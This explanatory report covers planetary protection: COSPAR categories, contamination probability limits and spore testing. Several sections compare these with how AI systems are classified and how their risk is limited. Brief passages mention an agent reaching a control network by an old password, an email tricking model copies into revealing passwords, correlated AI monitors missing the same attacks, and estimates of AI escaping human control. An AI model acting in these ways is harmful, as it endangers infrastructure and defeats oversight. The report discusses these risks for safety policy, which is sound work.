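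The last term cannot exceed 1, so a team that passes the hardware test would also pass the organism test and does not need to sterilise anything. If the chance that hardware arrives is 1 in 1,000, the team fails the hardware test but can still fly in the strict category by showing that the hardware would carry a living organism less than one time in ten, because 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. In estimating that chance, the team may count the effects of cleaning before launch and of radiation that kills microbes on the way.

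According to the National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020), the II* rule also used a limit of 1 in 10,000, but applied it to a single living organism. The new exit test is harder to pass because it counts hardware whether or not it is clean, so a team can no longer leave the strict category by promising to sterilise the craft.

#### Why temperature replaced liquid water

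COSPAR's earlier rules for icy moons were based on the presence of liquid water. The new ones use the lower temperature limit for growth, −28°C. Some very salty water stays liquid below −40°C, but the salt leaves too little water available for life, so a rule based on liquid water would flag places where nothing from Earth could grow.

Temperature alone is a cautious test because it also counts warm places that are too dry for growth. COSPAR exempts brief heating caused by a landing or crash, unless it opens a connection to warmer ice below.

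#### Ganymede, Titan and Europa

Ganymede probably has an ocean, but Grasset and colleagues found no quick way for material to reach it. Their model has a rigid lid of ice tens of kilometres thick above a softer layer that slowly churns. Faults reach only a few kilometres into the lid, and diffusion would take about 300 million years to carry material through 100 metres of it. In the softer layer, ice could sink at up to seven metres a year, and at that speed it would cross a layer 50 kilometres thick in about 7,000 years.

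COSPAR's minimum of 7,000 years is therefore only the time needed to cross the softer layer. Grasset and colleagues estimate that the whole journey to the ocean takes a few million years. Since the warmer ice lies beneath the rigid lid, the case for Category II is probably stronger than it appears in COSPAR's summary.

NASA's Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that will make repeated landings on Titan, was assigned to Category II in 2022, under the older rules. The ice above Titan's ocean is roughly 100 kilometres thick, and *The Dragonfly Mission to Titan* (Turtle, 2024) says the heat from the craft's radioactive power source could not melt through it. Turtle's team also considered ice volcanoes. They knew of one good candidate, thousands of kilometres from the landing site, and put the chance that it was active at about 1 in 1,000. They guessed that the chance of material being drawn down into the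 interior was a further 1 in 1,000, which gives a combined chance of 1 in a million. These figures are rough, but the mission would still pass if the combined chance were 50 times higher.

Pockets of water may lie close to Europa's surface. COSPAR expects the exit test to be very difficult to pass there. NASA's Europa Clipper, which launched before the new policy, shows what the strict category can involve. According to the *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024), sterilisation alone would have had to cut the number of microbes by a factor of ten trillion. Most spacecraft electronics could not survive that treatment. The team instead argued that the craft was very unlikely to hit an icy moon and leave debris on a part of Europa's surface that geological activity would renew by the year 3000.

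Dragonfly will land on Titan repeatedly but is in Category II, while JUICE is in the stricter Category III because of two flybys of Europa, which it should not touch. This makes sense if the aim is to protect habitable places, because Titan's ice keeps contamination out of them much more reliably than a planned flight path does. Dragonfly must still be clean, but Pontefract (2025), in *Planetary Protection for Dragonfly*, attributes its strictest cleanliness limits to a sensitive chemical instrument, which would otherwise detect contamination from Earth.

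### Six questions about a returned sample

COSPAR uses a different test to decide whether samples from small bodies and icy worlds need containment. The mission team asks whether most of the scientific evidence indicates that:

1. The body never had liquid water.
2. It never had a source of energy that life could use.
3. It never had enough organic matter, or suitable carbon compounds, to support life.
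4. It became hotter than 160°C after its liquid water disappeared.
5. It received enough radiation to sterilise life like Earth's.
6. Equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally, for example in meteorites.

A "yes" to any of the six questions is a reason to think the sample is safe, and is enough to release it from the containment rules. "Uncertain" counts the same as "no", so the return is restricted if none of the answers is "yes".

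Suppose a mission visits an asteroid that once contained water and still has organic matter. The answers to questions 1 and 3 are "no". Scientists know little about its energy sources, temperature or radiation, so they answer "uncertain" to questions 2, 4 and 5. If they have good evidence that meteorites of the same material regularly fall to Earth, the answer to question 6 is "yes" and the return is unrestricted. If a later study casts doubt on the match with the meteorites, that answer becomes "uncertain" and the return becomes restricted, even though nobody has found any sign of life.

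If scientists know nothing about a body, they must answer "uncertain" to all six of the test's questions, and the sample stays contained. But one favourable answer is enough to lift the containment requirement, even if the other five are unfavourable, and only most of the evidence has to support that answer. This is reasonable for a fact such as intense heating, which would probably have killed anything present. It is riskier if the favourable answer is barely more likely than not to be correct.

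The wording also leaves room for argument about icy worlds. Radiation would kill microbes on Ganymede's surface but could not reach its ocean. A scientist who considered only the surface sample might answer "yes" to question 5 for the moon as a whole, while one who considered where the sample's contents came from might disagree. *The COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had proposed restricting every sample from an icy world to avoid such arguments, but COSPAR adopted the six questions instead.

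### How AI rules classify systems

The main AI classifications in 2026 tend to be based on either the setting in which a system is used or the system itself. The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems by intended use. It prohibits a few uses, such as social scoring, and treats others as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or serving as a safety component in a water supply. Chatbot users must be told that they are interacting with AI, and most other uses carry few duties. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are stricter for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

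AI companies have mostly classified their models by capability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind has used "critical capability levels", and Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each company tests its models for dangerous abilities and strengthens its safeguards as those abilities grow.

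A capability level resembles one of NASA's old mission classes because it mainly describes the system, not where it will operate. The AI Act's use classes are more like COSPAR's list of targets. The Act also has a default similar to the one for icy worlds, since a system on one of its high-risk lists stays in that class unless it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Unlike a team bound for Titan, the provider makes the initial judgement itself and has no numerical limit to meet, though it must document its reasons.

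### A class for the system and its setting

Suppose a water company uses the same AI agent to prepare invoices, watch sensor readings for signs of a failing pump, and adjust the amount of chlorine in the water. The categories for these jobs are inferred from COSPAR's.

The model's capability level is the same in all three jobs, although a mistake in an invoice is far less dangerous than a mistake with chlorine. The AI Act accounts for this difference better. It would probably treat the chlorine controller as high-risk, because a failure could endanger people's health, but would not normally treat invoicing that way.

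But suppose the invoicing computers are connected to the network that controls the pumps, and an old password would let the agent in. Under a rule like COSPAR's, the company would have to account for the possibility that the agent might reach the control network, even though its intended use is harmless, just as JUICE's engineers had to account for a possible collision with Europa. The invoicing job would then start in something like Category III, where the main duty is to prevent accidental contact. The monitoring job would start there too, while the chlorine controller would be in Category IV because its job requires contact with the network.

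The company could move the invoicing job to a lower class by removing the connection. For monitoring, it could install a data diode, a device that lets sensor readings out of the control network but lets nothing in. Either measure would work even if the agent malfunctioned, much as Titan's ice would remain a barrier however many bacteria Dragonfly carried. An instruction to leave the pumps alone would be much weaker evidence for a lower class, because it works only if the agent obeys.

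Even with the diode, monitoring could cause harm. If the agent falsely reported a fault, an engineer might shut down a working pump. A good exit test would have to consider this route as well, so the company might ask engineers to check a second instrument before they act. COSPAR similarly asks for the mechanisms that could carry material through the ice, as well as the thickness of the ice.

Classifying by both system and setting would identify dangers that a list of uses misses, and would spare low-risk jobs unnecessary duties. But someone has to know how the setting is connected, and many companies have only a rough idea of what is on their own networks. Under a strict default, they would have to find out before they could claim the lighter duties.

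### Agents with no single target

JUICE's engineers knew long before launch which moons it would visit. The developer of a general-purpose agent does not know whether a customer will use it in a toy shop, a hospital, or both on the same day. Critics could reasonably conclude that classifying such a system by target is useless, and that developers should rely on capability levels instead.

The best reply is to classify each deployment instead of the model. Whoever chooses the setting would assign the class, and the developer would state which classes it had tested the agent for. Similarly, European law already gives a provider's duties to a business that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. Space missions with several targets also offer a precedent. Barengoltz and colleagues proposed giving these missions the highest category any target required, while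 relaxing the detailed duties at the less sensitive targets. If nobody could say where an agent would go, it would start in the strictest class, as a lander does on an icy world.

This works well when a company connects an agent to a known set of systems. It works less well for an agent with a web browser, which can move from a recipe site to a hospital's booking system in a single task without anyone choosing the new setting. The class would then have to depend on access, so that the agent could enter a more sensitive system only after meeting that system's requirements.

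Speed is also a problem. NASA selected Dragonfly in 2019 and assigned its category more than three years later, whereas a business may start thousands of agents in an afternoon. Software would need to check most deployments against standard classes, with experts reviewing unusual or dangerous ones. Even then, the scheme would not stop someone from downloading a model's weights and ignoring the rules. Developers still need capability levels for that case, because they can test a model before releasing it.

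## Numerical limits on the probability of contamination

Under COSPAR's general limit, the probability that spacecraft will contaminate a world during its period of biological exploration should be no more than 1 in 1,000. For icy worlds, the limit is instead 1 in 10,000 for each mission. Mars landers follow limits on spores, but those also came from a calculation that used 1 in 10,000.

When a limit on the probability of contamination covers a whole world, every mission there uses up part of it. Limiting only the probability for each mission doesn't cap the total, which rises with every launch.

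### Sagan, Coleman and the 1964 resolution

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman wanted a 99.9% chance that scientists would complete 1,200 experiments on Mars before anyone contaminated the planet. They chose this 1 in 1,000 risk of failure as the limit for the whole exploration of Mars, then worked backwards from it to find out how clean each spacecraft had to be.

They expected about 20 experiments on each lander, most of them unsuccessful, and guessed that an organism released on Mars would have a 1 in 100 chance of growing and spreading. They split the risk equally between landers and craft meant only to fly past or orbit. On these assumptions, each lander could have at most a 2 in 10,000 chance of releasing a living organism, and each flyby or orbiter at most a 4 in 100,000 chance of crashing.

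COSPAR's experts used this analysis, with slightly different inputs, at a meeting in Florence in May 1964. The resulting resolution, quoted in the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, called for a probability below 1 in 10,000 that "a single viable organism" was aboard any craft meant to land, and a probability of at most 3 in 100,000 that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter would crash. Accounts differ on when COSPAR formally adopted the 1 in 1,000 figure. Hall's *Planetary Quarantine*, a NASA account of the early programme, gives 1964. Harrison and North's *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (1973) gives 1966, and the National Academies quote a decision from 1969.

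*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which grew out of comments to a NASA subcommittee in December 1965, points out an arithmetical slip. Sagan and Coleman had used logarithms to base 10 where their equation needed natural logarithms, and the correct figure for landers was 0.75 in 10,000. The critique also shows that COSPAR's own figures made sense only if somebody launched about 555 landers, with nine in ten arriving safely:

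555 × 0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

The last two numbers on the left are the chance that a lander carries a living organism and the chance that the organism contaminates Mars. The result is the landers' half of the 1 in 1,000. COSPAR was planning for roughly a decade of exploration, in which 30 landers would have been more realistic. With 30, each lander could have had about a 1.7 in 1,000 chance of carrying a living organism, 17 times the resolution's limit.

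The 1964 limit applied to the chance of an organism being aboard the lander. If only one such organism in 100 would have gone on to contaminate Mars, the chance of contamination was at most 1 in a million. The present limit for icy worlds is the same number, but it applies to the chance of an organism reaching a place warm enough for growth, so COSPAR now allows much dirtier spacecraft.

### Rival accounts of 1 in 10,000

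NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a September 2026 directive that COSPAR's threshold was "simply based on the limits of dry-heat sterilization technology" of the time (reproduced in Cowing, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, 2026). Sherwood, Ponce and Waltemathe give a similar explanation in *A Historic Choice of Number*, but trace the number to the 1940s, when it reflected how well hospitals could sterilise their equipment. They add that the threshold first covered a series of missions and only later applied to each one, which is hard to reconcile with the 1964 resolution's reference to "any spacecraft".

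The limit of 1 in 10,000 first appeared in a 1963 study by Leonard Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Putting the ethics into planetary protection* (Cooper, 2018). Jaffe reasoned that three-quarters of the missions looking for life on Mars would probably fail to return useful data, and that robots were much less likely than astronauts to contaminate the planet. Neither reason explains why the limit should be 1 in 10,000 rather than, say, 1 in 5,000.

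The dry-heat explanation is plausible but incomplete. At a fixed temperature, each equal period of heating kills about nine in ten of the remaining spores, so the expected number of survivors keeps falling as long as heating continues. In the 1965 critique's example, a 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil carries about two trillion spores. Fifteen periods of heating would reduce the expected number of survivors to 2 in 1,000, and by the same arithmetic, a little over 16 would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. The real constraint may have been how much heat the electronics could survive, or how far microbiologists trusted a formula that they could not check at such low numbers.

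The National Research Council's *Current Status of Planetary Protection Policies for Icy Bodies* (2012) reports that the historical literature does not record COSPAR's reasons, and that the NRC committee could not construct a quantitative justification of its own. Jaffe's study came before the Florence meeting, so Sagan and Coleman's calculation probably helped justify a number that was already circulating.

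The committee considered a less arbitrary standard, under which spacecraft would have to be less likely to contaminate a world than meteorites carrying microbes from Earth. It feared that this might rule out exploring the icy worlds at all. It kept the limit of 1 in 10,000 because the number was cautious and the Viking and Juno missions had met it. It also wanted to avoid a debate over a new number, which would have distracted from what it considered worse problems with the method of calculation.

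### The Coleman-Sagan formula

The method is a multiplication, usually called the Coleman-Sagan formula. Different studies divide the steps differently, but a simple version is:

P ≈ N × S × R × T × G

- **N** is the number of living organisms on the spacecraft at launch.
- **S** is the chance that an organism survives the flight, including vacuum, radiation and the heat of arrival.
- **R** is the chance that a surviving organism gets out of the spacecraft, for example when a part breaks or wind erodes it.
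- **T** is the chance that a released organism travels to a place where Earth life could grow.
- **G** is the chance that it then grows and multiplies.

Strictly, the product is the expected number of organisms that grow. It is close to the probability of contamination, P, only when it is much smaller than 1.

Suppose a Mars lander carries 100,000 living organisms sealed inside its plastics and glues. Vacuum and cold do not reliably kill microbes, so assume half survive the trip. Hall lists a release probability of 1 in 10,000 for organisms buried in solid material. Experimenters at Boeing supported that figure by smashing and sandblasting pellets that contained microbes. The other numbers here are invented, including the assumptions that 1 in 100 released organisms reaches damp soil and 1 in 1,000 of those grows.

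100,000 × 0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00005

Of the 50,000 organisms alive on arrival, five escape the lander. On average, 0.05 organisms reach damp soil and 0.00005 grow. The chance of contamination is therefore about 1 in 20,000, so the lander meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Growth is the factor that scientists know least about. If it changes while everything else stays the same, the results are as follows.

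| Chance of growth (G) | Chance of contamination | Organisms the lander could carry within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 20 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 million | 2 billion |

Engineers would have to remove 98% of the organisms in the first row but could skip cleaning in the last. Better counts of the microbes aboard would hardly help, because an error of a factor of two in N is trivial next to an error of a factor of a million in G. The 1965 critique made the same point when it questioned whether NASA gained anything by swabbing its spacecraft.

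The range in the table is small by historical standards. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of the chance of growth on Mars varied by as much as a factor of 10 billion. According to the National Academies, one review committee's best estimate was 3 in a billion, with less than one chance in 1,000 that the true value was above 1 in 10,000. NASA used 1 in a million for Viking, which meant it had to heat-sterilise the whole of each lander, but not the orbiters. The committee's best estimate, about 300 times lower, would have made a much weaker case for heat sterilisation, one of the most demanding steps in preparing the landers.

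### Objections to multiplying the factors

In 2000 a National Research Council committee applied a longer version of the formula to Europa. The committee used seven factors, divided microbes into four classes by radiation resistance, and calculated a 3.8 in 100,000 chance of contamination. The 2012 committee rejected the method. According to the National Academies, it found that scientists might be able to estimate only one factor to within a few powers of ten, the chance of landing on a part of the surface that exchanges material with the ocean.

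The committee also objected that the factors depend on one another. The Europa calculation multiplied the fraction of microbes that survive the cruise by the fraction that survive radiation near the moon. But radiation also kills microbes during the cruise, and most of those would have died at Europa anyway. Suppose each stage alone would kill 999 microbes in 1,000. If surviving one stage is unrelated to surviving the other, one microbe in a million survives both. If the same hardy microbes survive each stage, one in 1,000 survives both, and multiplying the fractions understates the risk a thousandfold.

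Errors can also make the result too high. Many calculations treat growth as certain once an organism arrives, although most microbes have specific needs that few places meet. This may lead to cleaning requirements that are unnecessary or impossible to satisfy. The number of organisms at launch is also uncertain, because the standard test detects only those that grow in a laboratory dish. The committee thought the true number was almost certainly at least 100 times higher.

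It recommended against multiplying such factors unless data "unequivocally" establish the value, variation and independence of each one, a standard that hardly any calculation about another world could meet.

As a replacement, the committee proposed a decision tree with seven yes-or-no questions, answered one at a time. The questions concern whether the world has the conditions Earth life needs, whether material from the spacecraft could reach them, and whether any organism could survive moderate heating and then grow. A "yes" to any of the first six, such as a finding that the world lacks liquid water, releases the mission from strict measures. If only the seventh answer is "yes", engineers must heat the sealed components moderately. If every answer is "no", the team must sterilise the craft or perhaps cancel the mission.

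The decision tree avoids multiplying errors, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Someone has to decide how sure scientists must be before they answer "yes", and one of the questions is still whether the chance of reaching a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. The tree also takes little account of partial measures. A team that removes nine-tenths of the microbes on its spacecraft reduces the risk but may not change any of the answers.

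### Why COSPAR kept probabilities

In its current policy for icy worlds, COSPAR tells teams to consider the number of organisms at launch, their survival on the way, and their growth after arrival, much as it did before the 2012 criticism. It does not prescribe a format for the calculation. It allows a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of harm from the chances of the steps leading to it, or an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. A probability is probably more useful to engineers than a decision tree, because they can use it to compare the benefits of a safer flight path with those of more cleaning.

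The objection about dependence also applies more to simple multiplication than to probabilities in general. Harrison and North had proposed a remedy in 1973 in which analysts would first list the ways a landing might go, such as a soft landing near the equator or a crash near a pole. For each one, they would estimate how many organisms escaped and how likely those were to grow. A crash near a pole might both release more microbes and put them closer to water, and this method accounts for that connection.

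The Europa Clipper team built a model of this more careful kind, which the *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* calls "interdependent". Smith and Hendrickson (2022), in *Protecting ocean worlds*, report that the model first put the chance of contamination at 1.5 in 10,000, which was over the limit. They add that cleaning would have changed the total only if it cut the number of microbes by more than 11 orders of magnitude.

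Removing most of a spacecraft's microbes can leave the risk of contamination almost unchanged, even though the Coleman-Sagan formula implies that half as many microbes carry half the risk. If a craft has enough shielded microbes for a million to survive a crash, removing 99.9% of them still leaves 1,000 survivors, and one is enough to contaminate. The risk then depends almost entirely on where the craft crashes. The 2012 committee had already noted that most of the surviving organisms on a spacecraft are a threat if it lands in an active area, and none are if it lands elsewhere.

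Experts at a workshop in November 2018 accepted the model. They thought that its unverified assumptions had made the estimate too high and that better inputs could bring it under the limit. They may well have been right, but a team that has just failed a test has an incentive to look only for errors that made its estimate too high. Juno, a mission to Jupiter, met the limit only after its team added a factor for the chance that microbes would survive a high-speed impact with Europa. That factor was legitimate, and the team supported it with simulations, but every added factor is a probability, so it can lower the product and cannot raise it.

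### How missions share a limit

If ten independent missions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating a planet, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Ten missions thus use up the whole allowance of 1 in 1,000. For small risks, it is accurate enough to add the probabilities.

NASA used to divide the total permitted probability of contamination among missions in advance. Hall lists a share of 1 in 10,000 for each Viking launch and 4.5 in 100,000 for the earlier flyby Mariner 4. Planners favoured flybys and orbiters, which could often stay within their share through reliable guidance alone, whereas landers needed expensive sterilisation.

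Dividing a budget in this way requires knowing how many missions there will be. Sherry and Trauth (1966), in *A Model for Planetary Quarantine Requirements*, pointed out that failed missions need replacements, which bring new risks. They required a high probability that a programme would both succeed and avoid contamination within a fixed number of launches, and found that for some reasonable inputs no level of cleanliness could meet this requirement. For example, a programme that needs one success in three launches, each 80% reliable, has a 99.2% chance of succeeding, so it cannot reach a target of 99.9% even with perfectly sterile spacecraft.

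COSPAR's limit for icy worlds avoids this difficulty because it applies to each mission separately, but it does not limit the total risk. The 2012 committee considered 1 in 10,000 consistent with a 1,000-year period if each world received no more than one mission per decade. That allows 100 missions to each world, with a combined risk of about 1%, ten times the general limit.

A limit on total risk is much harder to meet for AI agents than for spacecraft, because a company can start a million copies of an agent in less time than it takes to build one spacecraft. If a million independent deployments had to share a total risk of 1 in 1,000, each could have a risk of only 1 in a billion. A developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was that low.

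Dividing the permitted risk unevenly among the agents would help. Suppose that 100 of the million agents control equipment at waterworks, and the rest prepare invoices on computers with no connection to anything dangerous. If those computers are isolated well enough to make the invoice agents' share of the risk negligible, each of the other 100 could have a risk of 1 in 100,000. That limit is still demanding, but evidence about the agents' settings can replace much of the testing that the model would otherwise need.

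### When all the copies share a flaw

Copies of one model do not fail independently. If a sentence in an email tricks one copy into revealing passwords, it will probably trick the others.

Harrison and North described the same problem with microbes. Scientists were unsure whether an organism could grow on Mars mainly because they were unsure about conditions there. In an extreme case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that every organism can grow on Mars, and otherwise none can. The chance of contamination is then 1 in 10,000 whether the lander releases one organism or a billion. A calculation that treats the organisms' chances of growing as independent gives about 1 in 10 for 1,000 organisms.

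The table applies this reasoning to a million deployments, each with a 1 in a billion chance of failing.

| How failures are related | Chance of any failure | Number of failures if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 |
| A rare flaw makes 1 copy in 1,000 fail | 1 in a million | About 1,000 |
| A rarer flaw makes every copy fail | 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 |

The average number of failures is the same in each row, but correlation makes failures less likely and much larger when they happen. This is mostly an advantage when protecting a planet, because the first successful colony of Earth microbes may do most of the damage. With AI, the larger failures are a serious problem. A hospital can cope with one faulty agent, but hospitals might not cope if all their agents failed on the same morning and there were no unaffected systems to switch to. The last row would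 count as the safest under a limit on the probability of any failure, so a sensible rule for AI would also need to limit how many copies could fail together. Regulators might require staggered updates or different models for backup systems.

Correlation also changes what a test can show. Harrison and North gave the example of a drawing pin tossed ten times. A person who is certain that it lands point up half the time would put the chance of ten point-up landings in a row at less than 1 in 1,000. Someone who has no idea how often it lands that way should say about 9%, because the early tosses are evidence about the pin. Similarly, a good result from one copy of a model is some evidence about all copies, at least in similar settings, and one serious failure is a reason to suspect the rest.

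The failure rates of layers of protection can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. If two AI monitors each miss 1 attack in 1,000, a developer might multiply the figures and claim that only 1 in a million gets past both. But monitors that run on the same model may miss the same attacks, in which case the second adds almost no protection. The 2012 committee found the same mistaken assumption of independence in the treatment of radiation.

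### Proposed risk limits for AI

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with part of the AI Act, sets no numerical limit. Under the code, developers are to decide in advance which levels of systemic risk they will accept, and they may estimate risk in numbers or words.

Some researchers want the risks of AI expressed as numbers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that people should tolerate a risk of human extinction from AI of no more than about 1 in 100 million per year. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI would escape human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who reportedly would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. Tegmark's estimate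 for a highly advanced AI was 90%. It drew on experiments in which weaker models tried to supervise stronger ones in games, so it depends heavily on whether those results hold for real systems.

Other researchers have concentrated on how to estimate the risk. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace the steps from each one to harm in society, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) come closer to the Coleman-Sagan formula in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimate the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, then ask how AI changes each factor. Cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts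 can check at least some of these estimates.

The probability of an unprecedented event cannot be estimated reliably. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, which leaves only personal judgement. In one large forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with a strong record. These estimates differ less than those for growth on Mars, but both are far above Russell's limit, and forecasters could agree and still be wrong. Harrison and North doubted that even scientists could make meaningful direct judgements about probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000.

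How much risk is acceptable is a question of values, so better estimates would not settle it. Sherwood told Cooper that the discussion of the 1 in 10,000 limit should be open and ongoing, and should include people without technical training, because no answer is final. The case for a wide discussion is stronger for AI, because it could injure people who never agreed to take the risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which developers decide how much risk is acceptable and use that figure to help choose limits on what a model may be able to do without stronger safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability limits, because developers can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate the risk of a catastrophe. COSPAR takes a similar approach to Mars landers. Its limit of 300,000 spores on a lander's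 surfaces came from calculations about the probability of contamination, but engineers only have to count spores to apply it.

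## Verifying cleanliness before launch and safety before deployment

Engineers check how clean a Mars lander is by rubbing parts of it with damp swabs and wipes, growing the bacteria that come off, and estimating how many spores the whole craft carries. Any microbe that survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows in a standard culture counts as a spore. Most are dormant bacteria with a tough coat, which protects them from heat, drying and radiation that would kill an ordinary cell. According to COSPAR, the Viking programme chose spores as its indicator because they are so hardy. A treatment that kills them will probably kill most other microbes too.

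### The spore test

NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) use slightly different swabs and laboratory equipment, but their tests have the same main steps. Under NASA's current standard, technicians:

1. Rub a damp, sterile swab over up to 25 square centimetres of a surface, or a damp wipe over up to one square metre, covering the same patch in several directions.
2. Shake the swab or wipe in sterile liquid and put it in an ultrasonic bath for two minutes to loosen the microbes.
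3. Heat the liquid to 80°C for 15 minutes, then cool it in ice. This kills most ordinary cells and leaves the spores.
4. Mix part of the liquid with a nutrient jelly in flat dishes, and keep the dishes at 32°C for 72 hours.
5. Count the colonies, which are spots of bacteria large enough to see. Each colony counts as one spore.

They also process an unused swab and a sample of laboratory-grown spores. If the unused swab produces colonies, somebody has contaminated the samples. If the laboratory spores produce none, the culture has failed.

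Most spores on a surface never become colonies, so engineers have to correct the count. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich (2026), in *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook*, give the European corrections. For a wipe, technicians assume that they recover 20% of the spores and culture 25% of the liquid, so only one spore in 20 produces a colony. In simplified form:

spores per square metre = colonies ÷ (area sampled × share recovered × share cultured)

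Suppose ten wipes, each covering one square metre, produce four colonies. The estimate is 4 ÷ (10 × 0.2 × 0.25), or 8 spores per square metre. If the wiped areas represent 50 square metres of hardware, engineers record 400 spores. In an example from the handbook, technicians sampled about a quarter of a 26-square-metre set of insulation, calculated 73.7 spores per square metre, and recorded about 1,900 spores for the whole set. Engineers may extrapolate this way only to hardware that has had the same cleaning and exposure.

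The method is accurate on average but imprecise. *Qualification of Membrane Filtration for Planetary Protection Flight Implementation* (Stott, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of 30 samples, each the size of a wipe sample and containing about five added spores. The corrected counts averaged 4.99, but eight of the 30 samples produced no colonies. Chance could explain this, because if each spore has a one in four chance of reaching a dish, technicians will miss all five about 24% of the time. Filtering the whole sample and culturing what the filter caught roughly halved the spread of the results.

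A count of zero therefore doesn't show that a surface is sterile. If the ten wipes in the earlier example had produced no colonies, the true density could still have been as high as about 6 spores per square metre, at 95% confidence. Zero counts are common. *Application of the ATP assay to rapidly assess cleanliness of spacecraft surfaces* reports that 250 of 272 samples from the spacecraft that carried the Curiosity rover grew nothing.

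Engineers cannot sample some surfaces, because water might short-circuit electronics or damage a lens coating. For these, they assume a spore density based on where the part was made, from 50 spores per square metre for a strictly controlled cleanroom to 100,000 for an uncontrolled factory. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich warn that the assumed values are often far higher than tests would show. These values count toward the mission's spore limit, so engineers have good reason to test whatever they can.

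### What the Mars limits allow

An ordinary Mars lander may carry no more than 500,000 spores in total, including those in bolted joints and inside materials such as glue and paint. The limits for exposed surfaces are lower, and some missions must meet much stricter limits. The table gives NASA's limits. In it, a "special region" is a part of Mars where Earth microbes might be able to multiply.

| Hardware | Most spores on exposed surfaces | Most spores per square metre, on average |
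|---|---|---|
| Whole lander, on most missions | 300,000 | 300 |
| Equipment that handles samples, if the mission looks for life or collects samples for return | 30 | 0.03 |
| Parts that touch a special region after driving or drilling | 30 | 0.03 |
| Whole lander, if it lands in a special region | 30 | 0.03 |

The two limits in the first row are equally strict for a lander with 1,000 square metres of exposed surface, because 300,000 ÷ 300 = 1,000. A lander with 100 square metres would reach the density limit first, so it could carry only 30,000 spores. One with 2,000 square metres would have to average no more than 150 spores per square metre to stay within the total limit.

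A machine that fits inside a rocket can have a thousand square metres of exposed surface because "exposed" includes every internal surface that air can reach. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich compare this to a laptop, whose fan and circuit boards would count as well as its case. The cells of honeycomb panels and the layers of insulation add a great deal of area.

Missions can meet the ordinary limits comfortably. Cooper, Chen and colleagues report in *Planetary Protection Implementation and Verification Approach for the Mars 2020 Mission* that technicians took more than 16,000 samples for the mission that delivered the Perseverance rover. The estimated total was 373,000 spores, including 38,600 on the hardware that landed.

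COSPAR traces the Mars limits to calculations about the probability of contamination, but Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich attribute them to more than 2,000 tests of the Viking landers before sterilisation. Both accounts could be right if NASA wanted a low probability of contamination and then adopted the level that careful cleaning had achieved. In that case, the limit of 300 spores per square metre mainly reflects good practice in the 1970s and isn't a threshold above which contamination becomes dangerous.

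The agencies also set different limits in some cases. If a crash could contaminate a special region, ESA allows a total of 15,030 spores, including those sealed inside materials, while NASA allows 200,000.

### The 30 spores nobody counted

A density of 0.03 spores per square metre is one spore per 33 square metres. If only one spore in 20 produces a colony, technicians would have to wipe about 670 square metres to expect one colony. They could not verify such a limit by counting, so they measure the spores before a final treatment and calculate how many survive it.

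The Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, are the model for this. The National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars* describes how workers assembled them in cleanrooms and used thousands of tests to show that each carried fewer than 300,000 spores on its exposed surfaces. They then sealed each lander inside a protective shell and heated it, keeping every part at 111.7°C or more for 30 hours. NASA credited the heat with reducing the number of spores ten-thousandfold:

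300,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30

NASA based the factor of 10,000 on laboratory knowledge of how *Bacillus subtilis*, a common spore-forming bacterium, survives heat. Dividing by that factor reduces 300 spores per square metre to 0.03. Engineers still retest surfaces after cleaning them with alcohol, but not after heating them.

The accuracy of the calculation depends on how well the reduction factor is known. Under the current European tables, surfaces need about 53 hours at 112°C for a ten-thousandfold reduction. The coldest parts of Viking would therefore no longer receive full credit for 30 hours of heating, although much of each lander was hotter for longer.

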